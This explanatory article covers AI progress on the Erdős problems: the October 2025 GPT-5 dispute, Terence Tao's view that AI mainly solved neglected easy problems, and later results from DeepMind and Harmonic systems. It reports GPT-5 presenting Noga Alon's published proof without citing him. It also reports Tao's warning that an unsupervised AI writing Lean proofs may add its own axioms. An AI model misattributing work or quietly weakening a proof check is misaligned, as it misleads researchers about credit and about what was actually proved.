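# Terence Tao's argument that AI has mostly solved the easier Erdős problems

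## What are the Erdős problems, and what did OpenAI claim about them in October 2025?

The Erdős problems are mathematical questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections) or graph theory (the study of networks of points joined by lines). The English mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on his website, erdosproblems.com, and since 2025 AI companies and hobbyists have treated the list as an informal test of whether AI can do research mathematics. AI systems have answered many of the questions, but Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued from late 2025 that most of the successes came from the neglected, easier part of the list or amounted to finding answers already in print. The background to his argument includes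 a public dispute in October 2025 over what OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had done with ten of the problems.

### Erdős and Bloom's list

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, staying with one colleague after another. He posed problems wherever he went, in papers and letters, and often promised money for a solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for questions he thought important or hard. He believed that a well-chosen problem isolates the essential difficulty of a field and so lets mathematicians measure their progress.

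Some of his questions did that. The unit distance problem of 1946, which occupied specialists for decades, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Other questions are minor. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It also reports that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and that the people who wrote the remark seem not to have noticed. Bloom himself warns in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty" and in how much effort people have spent on them.

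Bloom started the list in early 2023 for his own use, because he could not keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He hoped modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting questions. In August 2025 he added a comment function, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it.

He also had to edit the problems, because Erdős often stated them ambiguously and sometimes wrongly. Problem 75 matches the text of one of Erdős's own papers, but Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that the formulation in that paper was flawed. Wording matters even more now that many solvers check their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, software that verifies that every step of a proof written in its formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement being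 proved is the question Erdős meant to ask, so a mathematician has to compare the two. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the first part of problem 741 is false on one technical reading of "density", true on another and unsettled on a third.

On Bloom's site, "open" means that he knows of no published solution. He warns on the problem pages that he may have missed relevant literature, and asks readers to search for themselves. Erdős's questions are spread over many disorganised sources, and the answers are just as scattered. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney, now a mathematician at Columbia University, worked on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He later found that a 1976 paper had already solved it, but its title, *On a problem of P. Erdős*, didn't identify the problem.

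Sawhney tells that story in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. The collection reports that 685 of the list's 1,105 problems were listed as open on 31 October 2025, at the time of the dispute. By 1 September 2026, 652 of 1,217 were listed as open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The fall of 33 understates the activity, because the list also grew by 112 problems, so the number not listed as open rose by 145. On 17 October 2026, the site's database had 645 unresolved problems out of 1,221, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

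### The posts of October 2025

The episode began one idle evening, when Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too approachable to still be open. The problem concerns a set *A* of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most *r* members of *A*. The question is whether the integers that are sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a positive share of all integers. Sawhney would once have typed phrases into Google until he found a reference. This time, he told Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he gave the problem to ChatGPT, "and then it just told me there was a reference". The answer is yes, and the site's entry for *Problem #339* now credits it to a 2003 paper by Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne.

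On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the find on X. He wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it twenty years earlier. Bubeck himself put "solved" in quotation marks, and the post was clearly not a claim of new mathematics.

Sawhney meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his university post to work for OpenAI, and they searched the rest of the list. According to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, worded the result differently, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". Bubeck also now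 wrote that the model had found solutions, without the earlier explanation.

Secondary accounts disagree about the day. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, says Bubeck made his claim on a Friday, while Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, puts the blunder "over the weekend". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, had already reported the deletion of Weil's post before 6 a.m. New York time on Monday 20 October, so the Friday was 17 October, and the inflated claims, the correction and the retreat all happened over that long weekend. Bubeck's modest first post was on the 12th, which some accounts give as the start.

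Bloom publicly replied to Weil, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explaining that GPT-5 had found references to solutions he personally had been unaware of. (The Decoder misquoted him as saying "misinterpretation".) Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist by one's own petard". Weil deleted his post, most of the others also disappeared, and the OpenAI staff who had spread the claim, including Bubeck, apologised.

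All ten problems were "listed as open", but the descriptions "previously unsolved" and "open for decades" were false for all of them. The word "found" was ambiguous, because a mathematician may use it for locating an existing proof or for inventing a new one. By Marcus's count, 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post, and many readers thought "found" meant inventing new proofs.

### What GPT-5 had done

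Sawhney and Sellke describe their work in two sections of the collection that Bubeck and colleagues published on 20 November 2025. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. The prompts contained no hints about particular problems. Sawhney and Sellke automated many of the queries, used GPT-5 again to filter the answers, and then checked the references by hand. They report four kinds of result.

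| Result | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published solution located | 10 | 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (second part), 903, 1043, 1079 |
| Published partial progress located | 10 | 32, 167, 188, 750, 788, 811, 827, 829, 1011, 1017 |
| Misprint in the problem's statement corrected | 1 | 1041 |
| New idea contributed to a proof | 1 | 848 |

Sellke's October post had mentioned eleven cases of partial progress. The difference is probably due to the misprint, which now has its own category. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October, so ten complete finds come to roughly one problem in seventy.

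Problem 1043 shows why ordinary searches had failed. It concerns polynomials in one complex variable with leading coefficient 1, and the region of the plane where such a polynomial has absolute value at most 1. For the simplest example, *f(z) = z*, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. Erdős and two co-authors asked in 1958 whether the region always has a shadow of length at most 2 in at least one direction. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it does not, since some of these regions cast a shadow longer than 2.386 in every direction. But he did so in a brief side comment between two theorems, in a paper that also settled several other questions from the 1958 article, and the review of his paper in the standard database of mathematical literature did not mention it. Most of the work behind the comment is in an earlier paper of his, in German.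 GPT-5 found the comment, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

The solution to problem 515 was hard to find because it used different vocabulary. Erdős asked about integrals of powers of |*f*| along a path, where *f* is an entire function, meaning one that is differentiable at every point of the complex plane. The 1984 paper that answers his question is about subharmonic functions, a wider class defined by an averaging property, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Its result applies because the logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic. Specialists know this fact well, but a search for the words of the problem would not turn up the paper.

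Some of the finds also required a little mathematics. Problem 750 is about networks in which every small piece must contain a large set of points with no lines between them. The paper that GPT-5 located proves a slightly different result, that nearly all the points of each piece can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. The larger group is then a large set of points with no lines between them, which gives the partial result. This deduction is easy, and as far as Sawhney and Sellke know, the model made it unprompted.

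Problem 848, however, was unsolved. It concerns sets of whole numbers up to some large *N* in which *ab* + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any two members *a* and *b*, including when *a* = *b*. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set, since 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25, and they make up 4 per cent of all numbers. The question is whether any such set can be larger. The case *a* = *b* alone limits the share to about 10.5 per cent. Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro to improve on this limit, with a prompt based on a comment that Stijn Cambie had left on the site. GPT-5 Pro's argument was that if the set contains a number *b* that leaves neither remainder 7 nor remainder 18, the condition on *ab* + 1 for that *b* restricts every other member *a*, which lowers the limit to about 5.5 per cent.

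GPT-5 made many errors when it tried to develop the idea further, and the human mathematicians finished the proof. If the exceptional number is even, the limit falls to about 3.8 per cent, which is below 4 per cent, so no set of near-maximal size can contain it. Similar arguments handle the remaining cases. Sawhney and Sellke credit the first observation to another commenter, Wouter van Doorn, and say the model's step came between two stages of human mathematics. The model made a real but modest contribution to a new proof, which was not among the ten solutions in Weil's post.

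GPT-5's literature search was more useful than the dispute suggested. A mathematician who learns in an evening that a problem was solved in 1961 avoids months of wasted work. Olson wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", which is unfair in the case of the ten problems, because GPT-5 supplied references to other people's papers and OpenAI's staff described them badly. Sawhney and Sellke never saw the model invent a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney later took leave to join him there, so they had reason to be generous, but anyone can look up a reference. Bloom, who had the most reason to be annoyed, called the model's searching ability "already useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

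What Olson described happened elsewhere in the same collection. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. After several bad arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They worked out the other half themselves and believed they had a new theorem. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half was exactly Alon's proof, given without mentioning him. GPT-5 Pro found his paper in response to a fresh query. So a model that can find a source when asked for one can still present a known proof without citing it.

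After the October searches, Bloom, Tao and others also began to report on the site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a published solution to a problem and found none. Such a report, which Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate", makes an overlooked solution less likely but cannot rule one out.

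## What did Tao say AI was doing to the Erdős problems?

Tao made his argument piecemeal between November 2025 and March 2026, in interviews, in posts on Mathstodon (a social network popular with mathematicians), and on a wiki page where he tracked AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. He said that many of the open problems are fairly easy but hardly anyone has tried them, and that AI's successes come overwhelmingly from this group. He also said that people seldom report failures, and that the true success rate is one or two per cent. He concluded that a typical open problem was not yet within AI's reach.

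According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began working in January 2025 with two mathematicians at Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs and gradually improves them as it searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem. For a few months, the four gave it a new problem every day or two.

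### Problems that few people had tried

In a thread from about 30 November 2025, Tao argued that many Erdős problems were unsolved because few experts had ever worked on them. His wiki describes a core of very interesting, extremely difficult problems and a "long tail" of under-explored ones, many of them "low hanging fruit" for the AI tools of the time. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* (2026) quotes him as saying that the problems' difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude". It also reports his warning that if AI solves a question Erdős posed fifty years ago, that doesn't mean the question "resisted all human efforts" for fifty years, because quite possibly nobody had tried to solve it.

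According to the wiki, it is hard to tell in advance which problems are easy without an expert review of the literature. Its rule of thumb is that a problem probably belongs to the tail if it appears only once in print, with little record of anyone following it up. This is useful because anyone can apply it before a problem is solved. Without such a test, "easy" could just mean "solved by AI", which would make Tao's claim that AI has mostly solved the easier problems true by definition.

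Tao also said in the November thread that some problems are unexpectedly easy because their wording is flawed. In problem 124, for example, Erdős had twice left out a condition that made the question hard. Other problems had attracted specialists from the wrong fields. Problem 281 concerns an infinite list of whole numbers, with one remainder chosen for each. Suppose that, whichever remainders are chosen, almost every integer leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one number in the list. The question is whether some finite first part of the list is enough for this to hold for all but a tiny share of the integers, again whichever remainders are chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026. Tao commented on the problem's page that a competent specialist in the relevant part of ergodic theory (the study of long-run averages) could have solved it, but that most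 of the people who had looked at it were experts in other fields, whose methods did not suit it.

### Successes at the easy end

Tao compared the Erdős list to the Equational Theories Project, which he had launched in 2024. The project is about operations that combine two members of a set to give a member of the same set, as addition does with numbers. An operation may obey laws such as the commutative law, which says that *x* ∘ *y* always equals *y* ∘ *x*. Tao and his collaborators took 4,694 short laws and asked, for every pair, whether an operation that obeys one must also obey the other, which came to about 22 million questions.

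Most of the 22 million questions are easy for a computer. One example is whether the commutative law implies the associative law, that (*x* ∘ *y*) ∘ *z* equals *x* ∘ (*y* ∘ *z*). Rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample. Let *x* ∘ *y* be the winning move of the two. Order makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But (rock ∘ paper) ∘ scissors is paper ∘ scissors, which is scissors, while rock ∘ (paper ∘ scissors) is rock ∘ scissors, which is rock. A program can try huge numbers of small tables like this one. Automated methods that took little computing settled most of the questions, and people worked out the harder ones that remained. Tao expected something similar on Bloom's site, with AI solving the easy problems and making it clearer which ones are hard.

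The analogy is helpful but loose. A systematic procedure generated the 22 million questions, and no one had ever had a reason to ask most of them, whereas Erdős thought each of his problems worth writing down. A smaller share of his problems may well turn out to be trivial.

By mid-January there were enough AI-assisted solutions to look for a pattern. In a thread of about 13 January 2026, Tao described "an empirical tradeoff" between how much of the work AI does and how difficult or novel the solution is. He divided the recent solutions into four levels:

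| AI's part in the work | Kind of solution |
|---|---|
| AI does everything | Short proofs that mostly follow a standard technique, often with a very similar result already in print |
| AI modifies an existing solution, by a human or another AI | Improvements, such as turning a partial solution into a full one |
| AI supplies crucial calculations or key steps, in a complex exchange with people | Moderately complicated, novel solutions |
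| AI helps with code, numerical work, references or pictures | Difficult research papers, solved mostly by traditional human means |

Tao cautioned that the pattern in the table is partly a selection effect, so it doesn't simply measure how far AI can get alone. Running an AI system unattended is cheap, so people run it on hundreds of obscure problems at once, and it solves the ones with straightforward solutions. Mathematicians who spend weeks working with an AI tool will usually pick something harder. Even if autonomous AI were just as capable as a team of humans and AI, its successes would look easier on average. Tao also thought that purely AI-based methods had become more likely than human or mixed efforts to solve many of the easier problems.

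### Failures that nobody reports

In his post of 17 January 2026, Tao called reporting bias one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. He explained that people who try an AI system on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to announce it, and that few others share the news if they do. He recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes. From it, he estimated that the true success rate for the Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two".

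He then said that with more than 600 open problems, even this rate gives "an impressively large (and non-trivial) set of actual AI contributions". One or two per cent of 600 is six to twelve problems. According to The Decoder, he had given the same range a few days earlier for a slightly different quantity, the share of open problems simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help.

On 11 February Tao wrote that nearly 50 more problems had been marked as solved during a hectic two months. Fifty out of 600-odd would be about 8 per cent, several times the success rate he gave, but the 50 came from "a mix of human efforts, purely AI-generated proofs, and hybrid approaches", so they are not a count of what AI did alone. In a March interview with Tao for the episode *Terence Tao* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that AI programs had solved fifty problems. Tao answered that fifty-odd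 had been solved "with AI assistance", but later in the conversation he too spoke of the 50 that AIs had solved.

The wiki's caveats include the lack of negative reports and the fact that literature searches are often incomplete. Several times, AI "solved" a problem listed as open, and someone then found a solution already in print. Checking a proof in Lean does not remove every doubt either. The theorem may be misstated, and Tao warned in a post of 12 February that an AI writing a Lean proof without expert supervision may add its own axioms.

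### The median problem

Tao concluded on 17 January that the successes were "not yet a harbinger" that the median Erdős problem was within reach. Ranked from easiest to hardest, the median of the 600 open problems would be around number 300. A dozen solutions among the easiest problems provide very little evidence about whether AI can solve problems of that difficulty.

Tao's conclusion depends on the successes being concentrated among the easier problems, so that repeated attempts on a typical problem keep failing. A low success rate alone would not establish it. Suppose every open problem had the same 2 per cent chance of being solved at each attempt, and that the attempts were independent. After 200 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success would be 98 per cent, and AI companies could solve the whole list by spending more on computing.

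The February slowdown gave him some evidence for that. When submissions to the site dropped to nearly zero, he offered three possible explanations: media attention had faded, the easy problems had run out, or everyone had left to work on First Proof, a new contest with ten research-level questions and a deadline. By the time he spoke to Patel in March, he leaned towards the second. He knew of three separate attempts to run the most advanced models on every problem at once. These had produced minor observations and found some existing solutions, but had led to no further proof by AI alone. He also said that almost all of the 50 solved problems had "basically no literature", as his rule of thumb would predict.

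The usual objection, that many problems look easy only in hindsight, is fair when difficulty is judged from the length of the proof. A short proof is obvious once somebody has written it down, and Erdős himself had made at least a casual attempt at some of these problems without success. The objection is weaker against the evidence from the literature, since how often mathematicians had written about a problem does not depend on what the AI later found.

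### Breadth and depth

Tao acknowledged that the AI tools were improving. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in early January, he called it a milestone and "a demonstration of the genuine increase in capability of these tools in recent months". He wrote that the absence of errors in the proof of problem 281 impressed him more than the method did, because earlier models would almost certainly have mishandled the delicate limits in the argument.

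On 15 December 2025, Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for this mixture of strength and weakness. He meant an ability to solve wide classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which may involve brute force or tricks picked up from the training data. He doubted that anything like genuine general intelligence was within reach of current tools, but thought this weaker ability was becoming real and valuable. He compared the result to a magic trick that amazes an audience until someone explains it.

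In the interview with Patel, Tao compared the open problems to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high, others fifteen feet, and mile-high cliffs. AI tools were like machines that could jump two metres, higher than any human. They had found the low walls, but they could not jump partway up a higher one, hold on, pull others up and start again from there. Mathematicians make progress on hard problems by building up partial results, and Tao said the tools were really bad at that. Each new session also starts without anything the model worked out before.

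Tao thought AI stalled on problems that the standard methods could not solve. He told Patel that papers in the best journals typically solve about 80 per cent of a problem with existing methods and invent something new for the remaining 20. AI, he said, had become very good at trying all the standard methods, often with fewer mistakes than people make, but where none of them worked, its suggestions tended to waste more of his time than they saved. In the same month, Nicholson (2026), in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, an article on OpenAI's own forum, reported him as saying that AI now "saves more time than it wastes". The two remarks are compatible because the favourable one covers literature searches, plots, code and quick tests of an idea, while the unfavourable one concerns the hardest step of a proof.

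Tao said that human experts excel at depth and AI at breadth. In his view, mathematicians have organised their field around a few deep problems because they cannot work on thousands at once. AI can, so he argued that they should create large classes of moderately hard problems for it to work through, then concentrate on the "islands of difficulty" that remain. He made a similar case in his blog post *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), where he argued for a "complementary way to do mathematics" with broad communities and problems that are less deep. On this view, solving the tail of easier Erdős problems is worthwhile.

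He told Patel that after the next big advance in the models, people would try again and "a few more will be breached". He even expected AI to get lucky with some of the most prestigious problems in mathematics by finding an approach that everyone had missed. Others would then try the same tools on their own favourite problems and have the same success rate of 1 or 2 per cent. He believed that teams of humans and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer".

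### What the companies said

Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of the AI company Harmonic, contradicted Tao most clearly. At the end of November 2025 he announced that Harmonic's system Aristotle had proved problem 124, which he described as open for nearly thirty years, and that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer. Bloom replied that people had forgotten about the problem rather than spent thirty years trying to solve it, and that the paper Tenev cited posed a harder version. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, agreed that the paper's version was harder. Tenev and Tao therefore drew different conclusions from the solution. Their views of the future are harder to compare, since Tao's doubts about general intelligence concerned the tools that existed in December 2025. Tudor Achim, another founder of Harmonic, sounded much more like Tao. He said in January that he cared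 less about the jump in solved problems than about the fact that professors with reputations to protect were using the tools.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mostly repeated Tao's praise and left out the qualifications. On 9 January, Blockchain.News reports, he shared the news that Tao had confirmed that GPT-5.2 Pro had, for the first time, solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. Tao had said "more or less autonomously" and mentioned feedback after a first attempt. On 18 January, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026), Brockman publicised the proof of problem 281, saying that no prior solutions had been found and quoting Tao's description of it as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

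Tao had written that, but readers of Bloom's site soon traced the answer to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős, combined with a known theorem. Tao moved the problem to the part of his wiki for results with a precedent in the literature, noting that the AI's proof was still "rather different". Brockman's statement about prior solutions had been a fair report of the search so far, but both it and Tao's first classification went out of date almost at once.

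When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it made the more general claim that it now regularly saw its models "contributing solutions to previously unsolved—and increasingly subtle—questions" in mathematics and science. This is consistent with Tao's argument, because a company that tries hundreds of problems and solves 1 or 2 per cent of them will regularly see new solutions. OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed, which was the figure Tao wanted. In January, Tao added a note to his thread on problem 728, saying that people had quoted parts of it out of context and directing them to the caveats on his wiki.

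## Did the results up to mid-2026 fit Tao's reading?

Most of the results fit Tao's reading, although a few of the problems that AI solved had attracted more attention from mathematicians than his description suggests. The evidence comes from close study of individual solutions and from several attempts to run one AI system on hundreds of problems and count the results.

### Problem 124

Problem 124, which Vlad Tenev had presented as nearly thirty years old, has a proof that fits in a paragraph. The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. One such set is 3, 4 and 7, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of numbers in the set, with each power used at most once. Erdős and three co-authors asked this in 1996 with the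 smallest powers excluded. In two collections of problems from 1997, Erdős left out that restriction, which allowed *d*⁰ = 1.

With the 1s available, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, as Tao pointed out in his November thread. The criterion applies here to the list of all allowed powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. If the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. This works because each new term extends the range of possible sums without leaving a gap. In this example, the three 1s give every number up to 3, adding the 3 extends the range to 6, and adding the 4 extends it to 10.

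The last step is to check that the list always meets the criterion. Let *x* be the next term. For each chosen number *d*, let *d*ᵉ be the first power of *d* not yet in the list, so *d*ᵉ is at least *x*. The earlier powers, starting from 1, add up to (*d*ᵉ − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the chosen numbers is at least *x* − 1. So *x* exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by at most 1. The argument fails for the 1996 version because that list has no 1s, and the sum can fall further short of *x*.

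Harmonic's system Aristotle proved the 1997 version in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Bloom compared the problem to those in mathematical competitions and said he had just put it on the site and moved on. He speculated that Erdős had miswritten the harder question, but thought it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention such an easy argument. Possibly all four of its authors had overlooked it. The problem was easy in that a known method solves it in a few lines, but an expert might still not have noticed.

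### Problem 728

Problem 728 also had a faulty statement, but people repaired it before AI solved it. The question is how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where ! means a factorial, such as 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, so when *a* = 7, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10, *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by 2. Without a further condition the question is trivial, because if *a* = *n*, both products equal *n*! *b*! and *b* can be any size. The repaired version requires *a* and *b* to stay below *n* by at least some fixed percentage. Tao noted that people had reconstructed the intended question only in the preceding months, which helps explain why there was no literature on it.

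In January 2026, Kevin Barreto of the University of Cambridge used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026) translated it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The proof shows that the excess can be approximately any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that the excess is *k*. The task is then to find an *m* for which the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*r*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *r*. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For *m* = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

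Any digit of *m* that is at least half of *p* causes a carry, and between a third and a half of the possible digits are that large. A typical *m* therefore has plenty of carries. The division can still fail if one of the *k* numbers just above *m* is divisible by an unusually high power of *p*, but this is rare. The proof counts the values of *m* between some large *M* and 2*M* that have too few carries or are just below a multiple of such a power, for any of the relevant primes. These don't fill the interval, so at least one suitable *m* is left.

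Readers later found that a 2014 paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance had used very similar methods. He had proved that for each fixed *k*, the number *n* + *k* divides C(2*n*, *n*) for almost every *n*. The AI proof lets *k* grow with *n* and replaces *n* + *k* with a binomial coefficient. Pomerance then extended his own work to get similar results. So the AI had answered a question with no known answer, but an expert with the right background could have done it too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as "open but minor".

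Sothanaphan adds that modified versions of the argument also solved problems 401 and 729. One idea therefore appears as three successes in a count of solved problems. Barreto, who was partly responsible for all three solutions, stressed in the study by Feng and colleagues that the proofs closely follow earlier human arguments.

### Problem 1026

People and AI systems took turns working on problem 1026. Erdős had stated it so vaguely that commenters on Bloom's site first had to decide what it meant. In their version, someone takes a row of *n* different positive numbers and picks some that, from left to right, only rise or only fall. The problem is to find the largest share of the row's total that such a choice can always reach. If the row is four nearly equal numbers in the order second-smallest, smallest, largest, second-largest, the choice can include at most two of them, or about half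 the total.

In December 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove that the guaranteed share is 1/*k* when *n* = *k*². Tao ran AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, to look for the most awkward rows for other values of *n*, and the results suggested a general formula. Then Lawrence Wu, another contributor to the site, connected the question to another Erdős problem, about packing squares into a larger square.

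The connection comes from giving each number in the row a square with that side length. The square's right edge is at the largest sum of a rising selection that ends with that number, and its top edge is at the largest sum of a falling selection that ends with it. If a later number is larger, it can extend the rising selection, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier one, and if it is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside a square whose side is the best sum available. A limit on the total side length of the packed squares gives a lower limit on the share. The required packing result, which Jineon Baek, Junnosuke Koizumi and Takahiro Ueoro had already proved in 2024, completed the solution.

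Aristotle supplied a proof and AlphaEvolve supplied numerical evidence, while people chose the question, recognised the connection and found the paper that completed the solution. This matches the third level in Tao's table, where AI contributes key steps in an exchange with people. However, Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang had already published the case *n* = *k*² in 2016, and Feng and colleagues list 1026 among the problems on which AI-assisted work turned out to duplicate existing literature.

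### Running one system on hundreds of problems

Tao took his estimate of one or two per cent from the public log kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. The log's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, publishes attempts by advanced models, mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, on Erdős problems and on questions from the forum MathOverflow. Reviewers can mark an attempt with labels such as incorrect, trivial, already known, or correct only on a technicality. In the log, "solved" means only that the attempt produced a claimed solution, so counting those entries would greatly overstate the models' success. The log also depends on which attempts people submit and on volunteers to review them.

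Google DeepMind ran a more systematic test from 2 to 9 December 2025. Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language, which left 212 answers for mathematicians to examine. They judged 12 of these ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

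| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check were wrong. Most of the correct ones, 50 in all, were worthless too, because the problem on the site was misworded or Aletheia had misread a technical term. Checking in Lean would not have removed those 50, since their mathematics was valid.

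Feng and colleagues classify eight of the remaining 13 as already solved. Aletheia found the published solution in five of these cases. In the other three it produced a proof, and people later found an earlier one. The researchers searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and saw no sign of direct copying, but could not rule out that the model had learned the proofs in training.

That leaves five apparently new solutions, three of which answer only one part of a problem with several parts. The count was once nine but fell as the team and outside experts found more literature. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating proofs into Lean, credits the same DeepMind project with four solutions rather than five.

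According to the team's experts, none of the five was enough for a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The best is problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums must be irrational. The team called it "slightly non-trivial", and a group of mathematicians and AI systems later generalised the solution into a research paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had remained open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". This is almost exactly Tao's view, even though their company has a commercial interest in making its results sound harder. But Tao had advised the team on how to report its figures, so the two views are not fully independent.

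In the discussion of problem 124, the mathematician Joseph Myers had suggested running an AI system on every statement in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, and reporting all the failures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), another team at DeepMind, did much the same with the collection's Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* describes how they ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements available at the time. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote partial proofs and revised them after error messages from Lean, while a cheaper model ranked the drafts so that the agent could build on the best. If the agent had not proved a statement after 3,000 rounds, it stopped. It proved nine statements at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on failures.

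The nine statements belong to seven problems, because Formal Conjectures lists parts and variants separately. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Whether problem 741 counts as resolved depends on the meaning of "density". The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

Problem 125 is a good example of what the agent could do, and it comes from the same 1996 paper as the harder version of problem 124. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* is. The agent proved that they don't. Its proof uses values *X* where a power of 3 almost equals a power of 4. The members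 of *A* below *X* reach only about *X*/2 and those of *B* only about *X*/3, so no sum falls between roughly 5*X*/6 and *X*. The proof combines gaps like this at many scales to show that the share can get as small as one likes.

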